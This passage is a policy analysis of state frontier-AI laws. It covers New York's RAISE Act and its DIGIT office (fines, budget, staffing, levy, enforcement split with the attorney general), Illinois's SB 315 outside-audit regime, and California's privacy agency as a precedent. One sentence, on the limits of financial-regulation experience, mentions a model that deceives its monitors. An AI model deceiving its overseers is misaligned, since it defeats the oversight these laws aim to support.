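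A regulation that set a minimum score on a safety test would be harder to justify, because DIGIT's regulations have to implement the act, and nothing in the act requires a model to be safe. DIGIT can use its rulemaking power to make New York's transparency rules stricter, but probably not to add safety requirements.

### What a violation would cost

When New York opened its registration portal, a state spokesperson declined to explain how penalties for failing to register would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Under the act, after notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1,000 in under two seconds. The attorney general might also argue that the missing statement counts as a document the company had to transmit under the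 act, which would expose the company to the larger penalties.

Those larger penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report an incident or departs from its own framework. New York's penalties differ from California's starting with the second violation. For the same $20 billion developer, a $3 million penalty is still only about 79 minutes of revenue, compared with 26 minutes for $1 million. What counts as a "subsequent" violation under the act is also open to argument. If the attorney general proves three violations in one lawsuit, the maximum could be $7 million, or $3 million if the higher rate applies only to violations after a judgment.

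In the earlier example, a developer promised an outside test for biological weapons risk and then skipped it. DIGIT's staff could compare the published framework with the report released with the model and notice that the report was vague about outside evaluators. They could then write to the company's registered contact, who is responsible under the act for "receiving inquiries". The act doesn't say that the company has to answer. If the reply was evasive, DIGIT could pass its suspicions to the attorney general, but it could not obtain the test plans itself. New York would still be more likely than California to notice the problem, provided someone at DIGIT has the time and skill to look.

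### Hiring in the last months of 2026

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, nine months after she signed the act and 102 days before it takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches at Fordham Law School (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits the immediate job of turning a statute into forms, deadlines and procedures. DIGIT will need other people to judge whether a company's test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

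Before he arrived, DFS employees with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the act, with help from the state's Office of Information Technology Services and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The governor's office said more full-time staff would join DIGIT "in the coming weeks and months". The portal opened in November, with a registration deadline of 1 January 2027.

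New York does not appear to have published a headcount for the office since September. As of early December 2026, the only publicly known staff are one named full-time employee and an unspecified number of borrowed employees. They are enough to receive registrations, but whether they are enough to question a developer's risk assessment depends on who else has joined and how many of the borrowed employees return to their old jobs in January.

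### How many people the budget could support

DIGIT's reported budget is $10.4 million. The RAISE Act appropriates no money and specifies no budget, so this figure is best treated as unconfirmed, but it is reasonable to use for a rough calculation.

The cost of a DFS employee is easier to establish. In February 2025, the Public Employees Federation, a union of state employees, analyzed the department's proposed 2025–26 budget. Its *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025) lists a workforce of 1,441, a payroll of $227.2 million and total operating costs of $471.1 million. That is about $158,000 per employee in payroll and about $327,000 in total costs. As a check, the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* lists $1.7 million for ten new enforcement employees at the state's cannabis regulator, or $170,000 each.

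DIGIT needs a secure system for confidential reports in addition to the registration portal. The last column of this table includes an illustrative $2 million for such systems.

| Cost used | Per person | Staff from $10.4 million | Staff after $2 million for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS payroll only | $158,000 | 66 | 53 |
| New cannabis enforcement staff | $170,000 | 61 | 49 |
| All DFS operating costs | $327,000 | 32 | 26 |

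The staffing estimate based on payroll alone is too high because it leaves out other running costs, such as office space. Total operating costs presumably already include some spending on computers, so subtracting another $2 million counts part of that cost twice. About 25 to 35 people seems a fair estimate for an office that pays ordinary DFS salaries, and fewer if it has to pay more for technical experts. Hiring contractors instead would not allow for a much larger staff, because the department expected to spend $18 million on the equivalent of 58 full-time contract staff, or about $312,000 each.

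Thirty people could easily handle the paperwork. If ten companies registered, DIGIT would have three employees per company and would receive about 40 quarterly summaries a year. Checking the summaries would be harder. Each may run to only a few pages, but checking it could mean repeating an expensive test on a model that DIGIT has no right to use. Turnover would also hurt a small office. DFS expected to lose 194 employees in a year, about 13% of its workforce, and at that rate an office of thirty would lose four. If two of them were its only specialists in biological risk, DIGIT would have to rebuild that expertise.

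DIGIT is unlikely to be as short of money as most state AI offices. A November 2026 report by an association of state chief information officers found that 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% considered insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Those officials mainly manage their own states' use of AI, but they would compete with DIGIT for some of the same staff.

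### New York's levy

Large frontier developers must cover DIGIT's operating expenses, including indirect costs, in "pro rata shares". This avoids the weakness of the California initiative's fixed maximum rate, because if one company left New York, the others would pay more. Eight companies sharing $10.4 million equally would each pay $1.3 million. If two left, the other six would each pay about $1.73 million, which is still less than 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

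The act doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. Shares based on total revenue would put most of the cost on companies such as Google and Meta. Equal shares would be simple, but would be hardest on a company just above the $500 million threshold. DFS could also count registered models or training compute, which would more closely reflect how much work each company creates for the regulator. DFS will have to choose a method before it can bill companies, and a company that dislikes the method may challenge it.

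DFS began regulating virtual currency companies in 2015, but its governing law did not let it charge them for the cost of supervision, as it already charged banks and insurers. The legislature granted that authority in the state's 2022–23 budget, and DFS adopted the levy in 2023, as described in Mondo Visione's *New York Department Of Financial Services Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris Announces Adoption*. The department said the money would let it keep adding "top talent" to its virtual currency team. Legislators wrote the levy for frontier developers into the RAISE Act itself, which avoided another eight-year gap.

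A levy also protects DIGIT from the state's budget problems. In January 2026, the New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026) projected that the governor's proposals would leave gaps of $6.0 billion in 2027–28 and $12.5 billion two years later. An office that relied on the General Fund would have to compete for money in those years. But the levy could not have paid for most of the preparations in 2026 because the act was not yet in force, so DFS presumably used its existing budget.

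### The attorney general's ASSET unit

James's new team is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose new policies and provide technical expertise for investigations elsewhere in her office. StateScoop reported that the unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit belongs to that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

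ASSET appears to be the first state enforcement team organized solely around AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). On 27 November, five weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, the attorney general was still looking for lawyers to staff ASSET. The team will also enforce laws on chatbots that fail to respond to signs of suicidal intent, intimate images shared without consent, undisclosed AI-generated performers in advertisements, and data security. Some of these cases involve identifiable victims and familiar kinds of evidence, so they may well take priority over a dispute about the wording of a safety framework.

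The attorney general has her own ways of learning about violations. In September 2026 she urged people who work in AI to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section like the one in SB 53. But it doesn't stop employers from firing people who use it, so an engineer in New York would have to look to other laws for protection.

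She can also bring claims under those other laws. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists the SHIELD Act, which is the state's data security law, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. A future break-in like the one at Hugging Face might fit the hacking law better than the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident. Her office also helped draft the RAISE Act, so ASSET starts with some knowledge of the statute.

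### Whether two enforcers are better than one

DIGIT can punish a company for failing to register, but the attorney general handles nearly everything that concerns safety. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that the office enforces certain provisions and the attorney general enforces others. Other descriptions tend to make DIGIT sound stronger than it is. The act's sponsors said that the new office would "enforce the law", and Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, credits DFS with broad enforcement authority.

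This split delays enforcement. DIGIT reviews an incident report and then decides whether to forward it, since the act requires it only to "consider" sending reports and summaries to the attorney general. ASSET then has to study the same facts and open an investigation before it can compel the company to produce anything. Each may also assume that the other is checking frameworks, because the act doesn't clearly assign that job to either.

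The handover should nevertheless take days or weeks, a short time compared with the rest of a case. A company's lawyers can cause far more delay than a referral between two offices. In California, where no second agency was involved, OpenAI had still not answered the attorney general's detailed questions weeks after his subpoena. DIGIT could shorten the process further by forwarding every incident report the day it arrives, which the act already permits.

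One clear advantage of separating DIGIT from the attorney general's office is that each can act when the other does not. The superintendent of financial services works for the governor, while New Yorkers elect the attorney general. A governor who wanted to please AI companies could tell DIGIT to be lenient but could not stop the attorney general from opening a case based on a whistleblower's letter. If an attorney general lost interest in AI, DIGIT could still collect reports, tighten its regulations and describe the problem in its yearly report to the legislature, due from 2028.

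Another argument for the split is that companies may be more open with an office that can't sue them. This is much less convincing, because DIGIT can forward what it receives, so a careful lawyer will draft every quarterly summary assuming ASSET may read it.

Leaving lawsuits to the attorney general is therefore reasonable, but giving DIGIT no power to obtain documents was a mistake. In the first days after an incident, officials need logs and test records to find out whether the danger is continuing, before anyone knows whether there will be a lawsuit. Requiring developers to answer DIGIT's questions within a fixed time would help officials get that information and give the attorney general better records to work from.

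### The research center at Binghamton

In November 2026, New York launched the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. The center will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The state announced the project in January, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers.

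The $55 million isn't comparable to DIGIT's reported budget, though it is more than five times as large, because capital usually pays for buildings and equipment and a donation may have to last many years. If all of it were spent on operations over ten years, it would provide $5.5 million a year, enough for about 17 people at DFS's total cost per employee.

University researchers could supply expertise that a financial regulator lacks. They can compare different companies' biological risk tests and recognize when a threshold is so high that no model would ever reach it. A university may also find it easier to recruit them because it can offer academic work that a compliance office can't. Developers must publish their frameworks, so the university center can start reading them without permission.

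DIGIT must restrict access to the summaries of internal risk to authorized staff, though it may share them with other governmental entities. A center at a public university might count as one, but developers could object to academics seeing sensitive information about their unreleased models. The RAISE Act gives the center no powers, so it can't require a company to provide a model for testing. Its independence will depend on its donors and what they expect. If AI companies or their investors gave much of the money, the center should disclose that before it reviews their frameworks.

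### Whether a financial regulator is a good home for AI oversight

New York's choice of DFS extended a financial regulator's authority to AI developers that may have nothing to do with finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. The state could have chosen its homeland security division, as California used an emergency office, or created a new agency. DFS already had lawyers, a system for collecting levies, cybersecurity staff and experience punishing companies that break its rules.

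DFS's most relevant skill is comparing what a company writes about risk with what it does. On 10 September 2026, DFS issued cybersecurity guidance based partly on faults it had observed when examining financial firms. According to Lowenstein Crypto's *Crypto Brief*, these included incomplete lists of computer systems, poor documentation and a disconnect between firms' risk assessments and their actual controls. A safety framework could fail in the same way if a developer describes a serious risk correctly but has no safeguard that deals with it.

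But DFS found these faults by examining the firms, and the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no comparable right to examine a developer. The department may have general investigative powers it could try to use, but lawmakers wrote those with financial businesses in mind, and an AI company would have good reason to challenge them. This considerably weakens the case for putting DIGIT in DFS, because the department is good at inspections, and without them DIGIT's work is mostly reading that many other departments could do.

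The virtual currency program is the best evidence that DFS can learn an unfamiliar industry. The department calls itself the first regulator in the country to supervise virtual currency companies for financial soundness, and it modeled its approach on banking supervision. That experience is only partly relevant to AI, because a company that holds customers' money resembles a bank more than an AI developer does. For virtual currency, DFS could start from requirements for capital reserves and money laundering controls, but it has no equivalent for a model that deceives its monitors. Frontier models and finance overlap most in computer security, particularly in protecting model weights from theft.

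Being inside a large department has practical drawbacks too. DIGIT's reported budget is about 2% of DFS's operating costs, so a bank failure or a crisis at an insurer would easily push the office down the superintendent's list of priorities. DFS was also replacing what Insurance Journal (2025) called "outdated, fragmented systems" with a single portal, a project it expected to take three years from March 2025. The project could save DIGIT from building all its own systems, or leave it waiting for the department's engineers.

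On balance, placing DIGIT inside an existing regulator was a sensible way to start quickly. Its portal was running before the act took effect, although its first full-time employee had started only that autumn. A new agency would first have had to rent an office, set up a payroll and hire a leader. This advantage shrinks over time because it comes from shared services rather than knowledge of AI. If DIGIT still depends on borrowed bank and cybersecurity specialists in 2029, placing it inside the financial regulator will have delayed the expertise that a dedicated agency is supposed to build.

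### Support, opposition and a stronger bill

The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the new office as one of the main improvements on SB 53. They stressed that developers would pay for it and said they had passed the bill against "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

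DIGIT had some support in the industry. In January, the trade group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal as "forward-thinking" and said it would provide a clear and consistent framework. Nobody yet knew the details of the levy or the regulations, but the reasoning is plausible. A company subject to several state technology laws may prefer getting answers from one office to facing a series of investigations by the attorney general.

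A White House official, by contrast, told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Federal officials have made the same objection to other states' rules. The RAISE Act shows little sign of such a conflict, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Crowell & Moring concluded that the New York, California and Illinois laws together have created a national standard in practice. DIGIT could change that if it used its rulemaking power to require reports that no other state requires.

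Gounardes already considers the act too weak. At the end of October 2026, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0, described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would require state-licensed "frontier examiners" to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. It would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York.

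The bill would also change who is covered, applying to companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products, which has only the lighter duties today, would face the full set of requirements. Covered companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research their own models carry out, and report any significant increase in risk within 72 hours.

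Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that the state needs experts with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't run "circles around them". He noted that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. Licensed examiners would carry out inspections, which DFS relies on in finance but the current act leaves out.

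The power to limit computing would be much harder to use. DIGIT would have to show that a particular amount of training creates a particular risk, against a company that knows far more about its own model and could lose billions of dollars from a delay. An office of about thirty, most of them hired to administer filings, could not do that reliably. If lawmakers want DIGIT to have this power, they should first let it build a technical team, which the existing levy could fund.

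## Illinois's SB 315: compulsory yearly audits by outside firms

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires every large frontier developer to hire a private outside firm each year to audit whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York clearly assigns anyone to make this check. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit is the law's most notable departure from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and that New York removed one from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations.

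The law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must register with the state, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish basic facts about new models. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. Some press accounts, including *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), give the 2028 date for the whole law.

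Most of SB 315's definitions match California's almost word for word, including the four kinds of critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack probably would not have been reportable in Illinois either. An audit might still have revealed the weak monitoring behind it if OpenAI's framework had promised better monitoring.

### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which contains most of the duties that Illinois shares with California and New York. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that had hidden an incident from the state. The auditor would still have a good chance of finding the incident, because the company's framework must explain how it identifies and responds to such events.

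The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promises, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something dangerous. The law firm Akerman calls the Illinois law "intentionally modest". A July 2026 federal bill, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would go further by having licensed verifiers assess the "adequacy" of a framework.

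### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. The law doesn't expressly bar an audit firm from selling the same developer other services, such as advice on writing its framework, although a strict reading of "financial interest" might rule this out.

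An early version of the bill said little about who could do the audits. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained to a committee that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from doing them, according to the newspaper group CNHI. Legislators then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in outside specialists. Auditors still don't need a license or advance approval from a state office.

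The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for documents about biological weapons or the security of model weights. But an auditor who can't keep copies will have trouble defending the findings, and nobody else will be able to check them. The law also mentions only "materials", so a developer could argue that the auditor has no right to run tests on the model itself.

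In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must describe the methods and kinds of information used, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

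Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law.

| Material | Auditor | State offices | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and reports on new models | Unredacted | Published version | Published version |
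| Audit report | Writes it | Redacted copy | Redacted copy and a summary |
| Auditor's notes and working papers | Yes, within the developer's security rules | Only if the state obtains them some other way | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, where the audit needs them | Yes | No |
| Critical safety incident reports | Where the audit needs them | Yes | Anonymized yearly totals from 2029 |

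The state therefore receives the same version of the audit as any member of the public. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it then too. The grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets and national security, are much the same as in California. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain a full copy sometimes, because they exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from the public records law. The most likely way for officials to get a full copy is for the attorney general to subpoena it under older investigative powers.

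The developer in the earlier example, which skipped a promised test for biological weapons risk, would find the omission harder to hide in Illinois than in California or New York. An auditor would ask for the contract with the outside experts and the test results, and the developer would have neither. The audit report would have to describe a material deviation, and the developer could hardly claim that the lack of a test was a trade secret.

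The discovery could come very late, though, because the law requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the developer released the model in January 2028 and received the report that December, the public might not learn of the skipped test until January 2029. By then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

### The two state offices and their powers

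Developers must send critical safety incident reports to the emergency management agency and the attorney general at the same time, and both must review them. Illinois therefore needs no referral step like New York's, where DIGIT decides whether to forward a report.

The emergency management agency also collects registrations and summaries of internal risk, and from 2029 it must report to the legislature every year. Like DIGIT, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration. The law doesn't let the agency demand a company's records or stop a release. It also doesn't let the agency write regulations, as DIGIT can, so Illinois can't define an adequate audit by regulation under this law.

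Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official print of the law, caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. They apply to the same violations as New York's, and also to failing to get an audit. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, a developer could save money in the first year by refusing to have one, though the savings might not last once customers and journalists noticed.

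Illinois protects a wider group of whistleblowers than California does, which should make the audits more useful. SB 315's own whistleblower section covers safety staff who report to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list auditors as recipients. A separate amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act fills most of that gap by barring retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, no matter who receives the information. An engineer outside the safety team who told an auditor about a skipped test would probably be protected.

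The law appropriates no money. Large frontier developers must instead pay pro rata shares of what the emergency management agency expects to spend on administering the law, plus any shortfall from earlier years. Like New York's law, it doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. It is also unclear whether the levy can cover the attorney general's work, since the agency sets and collects the levy.

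As of early December 2026, Illinois does not appear to have published a headcount or budget for enforcing SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5676* (2026), a budget bill filed in February, proposed $1.95 billion for the whole emergency management agency in the year starting July 2026. Two-thirds of that was federal money, and only $27.7 million came from the state's General Funds. An AI office with DIGIT's reported budget of $10.4 million would use more than a third of that General Funds money, so the agency could hardly fund one without the levy.

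### What the state still has to do itself

Outside audits spare Illinois the work of inspecting developers, but someone in state government still has to read them. The law doesn't assign that task to anyone. It requires both offices to review incident reports, but only to receive the audits.

Someone who reads all the audits might spot a weak one fairly easily. Suppose two developers have promised outside tests for biological weapons risk. One auditor examined the contract and the test records and interviewed the testers, while the other read the company's policies and held a video call with its head of safety. Both would have to describe their methods, so an official comparing the reports could see the difference unless redactions hid it. Watchdog groups and rival auditors could make the same comparison from the published copies.

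It takes more expertise to notice that an auditor accepted a poor test as a real one. A developer might ask its model 20 easy questions about viruses and call this an expert evaluation. An auditor with no background in biology could honestly record that the test took place, and a reader without that background would see nothing wrong. One or two technical specialists at the agency, or a contract with a university, could make the agency much better at catching such tests.

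Acting on a weak audit is even harder, because the law sets no penalty for careless auditors and gives the state no way to disqualify them. By contrast, a federal board inspects the firms that audit listed companies' accounts and can bar those that do poor work. In Illinois, the attorney general would have to sue the developer for failing to obtain the required audit, perhaps arguing that the auditor was not competent. The developer would reply that it hired the auditor in good faith and that there is no agreed standard for a proper audit.

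### Whether there are enough auditors

The main objection to SB 315 concerns its auditing standards. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing, where accountants have detailed written rules. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators that no such standards exist for frontier model safety and that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or face fines. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) also saw too few qualified firms and no consensus on standards. TechNet objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

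Part of NetChoice's testimony opposed a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a provision on children's emotional distress, but neither is in the enacted law. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits too expensive for businesses with few or no lawyers. But the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it begins 90 days after a company crosses that threshold.

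The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2026) made a more constructive case when it asked Pritzker for a veto. It wanted Illinois to study the problem first, as Virginia had decided to do. Virginia's study covers whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what it would cost to oversee independent verifiers and whether a state agency could license them. Illinois would benefit from answers to all three questions, but it could have ordered a study and kept the 2028 deadline, and it still has a year to look into them.

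State Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that the firms already exist. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, a group of lawmakers had researched the market, and Didech pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that a legal duty will encourage auditors to enter the field and develop methods, and that the almost 18 months between signing and the first audits give them time to prepare.

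Guaranteed customers should attract auditors but are less likely to produce good standards, because developers may prefer undemanding auditors, as they may with California's IVOs. Someone other than the developer has to define an adequate audit. The center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on this, which the agency could do without new legislation if it had staff who understood the subject.

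The best answer to the trade groups is the audit's narrow scope. Checking whether a company signed a contract, ran a test or told its directors about the results takes access and persistence more than a new science of AI safety. The shortage of experts matters most when a promise is technical. Auditors also can't test vague promises, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the center quotes from existing frameworks, and yearly audits give companies another reason to write them.

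The risk to companies therefore seems small. If a developer tried and failed to find a qualified auditor in 2028, the attorney general could choose not to sue, and in any suit the court would have to consider the severity of the violation. More likely, every developer will find an auditor, some audits will be poor, and the state will accept them all.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law

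OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to hire auditors, backed SB 315, which is some evidence that compliance is possible. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes. Anthropic opposed that bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another transparency bill. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that SB 315 came out of negotiations that included both companies. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 in May, and the House by 110 to 0. Late amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information responded to concerns from Anthropic, the emergency management agency and others.

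Anthropic's stated reason was that "enforceable accountability" matters more as models grow more powerful, and it hoped other states and the federal government would build on the law. OpenAI mainly wanted uniform rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) explained the company's view that, until Congress acts, states can create a national standard in practice by passing similar laws. Ann O'Leary, another OpenAI executive, defended the audits in the Daily Herald piece *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, writing that the state would not have to rely on companies' own claims of compliance.

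These reasons may be sincere, but the law also suits both companies, which can afford auditors, already publish frameworks, and decide what those frameworks promise. Lehane also argued that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. That is a fair point about testing models for weapons risks, which may require classified information. It is a much less convincing reason for Illinois to do without technical staff, because officials who can't follow an audit have to trust an auditor the developer chose.

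## The California Privacy Protection Agency: how long a new regulator takes to start enforcing

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, when they approved Proposition 24 in November 2020. The agency enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people find out what data companies hold about them and stop companies from selling it. It issued its first fine under that act in March 2025, 52 months after the vote. A dedicated AI agency would face many of the same obstacles, and the privacy agency's budgets and board papers show where much of the time went.

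### From the vote to the first fine

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Voters approve Proposition 24 |
| March 2021 | The five-member board takes office |
| October 2021 | Ashkan Soltani becomes the first executive director |
| 1 July 2022 | The agency misses its deadline for final rules |
| 3 February 2023 | The board sends its first main set of rules for final state approval |
| 1 July 2023 | Enforcement of the rules is due to begin |
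| November 2024 | First fines, for data brokers that had not registered with the state |
| March 2025 | First fine under the privacy act: Honda, $632,500 |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, a rural retailer, $1.35 million |
| November 2026 | FedEx, $2.975 million, the agency's largest fine so far |

Much of the delay was planned. Proposition 24 gave the agency until July 2022 to write its rules and gave companies another year before enforcement began (Assembly Budget Committee, 2022). Fines under the new rules therefore could not have been expected in the first 32 months.

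The rules were seven months late when the board approved them, according to a meeting transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023). The California Chamber of Commerce then persuaded a judge to postpone enforcement until March 2024, but an appeals court reversed the order a few weeks before it would have expired.

Investigations took up most of the remaining time. In July 2024 the agency's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, told the board that enforcement actions took an average of 18 months or more, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways from the CPPA's July 2024 Board Meeting* (2024). The Honda case came out of a review of carmakers that began in 2023. The same review led to a fine of more than $375,000 for Ford, but not until February 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Continues To Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights*.

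The agency's enforcement sped up after its first few cases. It had brought three cases under the privacy act before February 2026, when it fined PlayOn Sports, a ticketing company for school sports, $1.1 million (Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M For CCPA Opt-Out And Notice Violations* (2026) counts it as the fourth). In November 2026 it announced four fines in two weeks, against FedEx, Hertz, the clothing company Filson and the vehicle maker Polaris. These totaled about $5.7 million, compared with $3.8 million for the first five fines.

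An AI commission created in California in January 2027 would issue its first fine in May 2031 if it kept to the California Privacy Protection Agency's schedule.

### Guaranteed money and empty posts

The slow start was not due to a lack of money. Proposition 24 guaranteed the agency $5 million from the General Fund in its first fiscal year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living, according to Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020). The agency had trouble spending its budget, and its *Budget Update and Planning* (2023) reports that the agency moved $6 million of the $10.9 million for 2022–23 into the following year, for media and outreach.

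The figures below come from the agency's budget and hiring papers and from legislative budget documents. California's fiscal year runs from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Authorized posts | Staff in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | $5 million | Not published | Board only |
| 2021–22 | $10 million | 7 by March 2022 | Not published |
| 2022–23 | $10.9 million | 34 | About 19 permanent, or 25 with limited-term staff |
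| 2023–24 | $12.1 million, plus the $6 million carried over | 48 | Not published |
| 2024–25 | $14.2 million spent | 52 | More than 40 |
| 2025–26 | $16.6 million | 53 | 43 permanent and 4 temporary in July 2025 |
| 2026–27 | $19.7 million | About 62 | Hiring under way |

The California Privacy Protection Agency hired its enforcement staff late. In its first full staffing plan, from March 2022, it asked for seven people in public affairs and one in enforcement. The agency's *Hiring Update and Diversity Metrics* (2023) shows that only 10% of permanent enforcement posts were filled in September 2023, two months after enforcement was due to begin. The enforcement division grew from one person to about a dozen by July 2024, according to TrueVault's *CPPA Gives Update on Enforcement Efforts* (2024).

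An agency needs rules before it can enforce them and a payroll before it can hire investigators, which partly justifies this order. But the enforcement date had been in the law since 2020. If recruiting investigators takes a year and finishing a case takes another 18 months, an agency that waits for its rules before it starts recruiting adds a year to the delay.

The agency also did not receive the guarantee's cost-of-living increases automatically. It did not claim them in its early years and had to ask for them in 2023, when it received an ongoing $1.2 million a year and a single payment of $602,000 for the years it had missed. Any growth beyond that has to go through the ordinary state budget, so the governor's Department of Finance and the legislature decide how many people the agency may employ.

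The General Fund supplies 64% of the agency's current budget, fees that data brokers pay to register supply 29%, and the rest comes from a fund that holds privacy penalties, according to *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026). The fees create a cash problem because they arrive only once a year, in January. The agency expected the data broker fund to run short for the first half of 2026–27 and asked for permission to borrow up to $1 million, according to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). New York and Illinois, which plan to fund their AI offices through levies, could have the same problem if they bill companies once a year.

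The agency's current budget comes to $318,000 for each of its roughly 62 posts. New York's Department of Financial Services has a similar figure, $327,000 per employee, so the estimate of 25 to 35 people for DIGIT looks about right.

### Ten thousand complaints

The agency began accepting complaints in July 2023 and received 2,176 in roughly the first year, according to DataGuidance's *California* (2024). In 2025 it received more than 6,000. The law requires the agency to respond to a large share of them.

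Complaints give the agency evidence, but they arrive faster than it can investigate them. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) found that each enforcement attorney had about 58 privacy cases and that thousands of cases were awaiting investigation. Attorneys were spending a quarter of their time reading new complaints, which left less time to pursue old ones. The agency had also moved staff from privacy investigations to data broker work for more than a year, because a newer law, the Delete Act, had assigned it that work before it requested staff for it.

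The legislature can easily add duties to a new regulator, because each one looks small and an existing agency is the obvious place to put it. DIGIT could end up in the same position if New York also has it oversee chatbots and social media.

### Two enforcers of one privacy law

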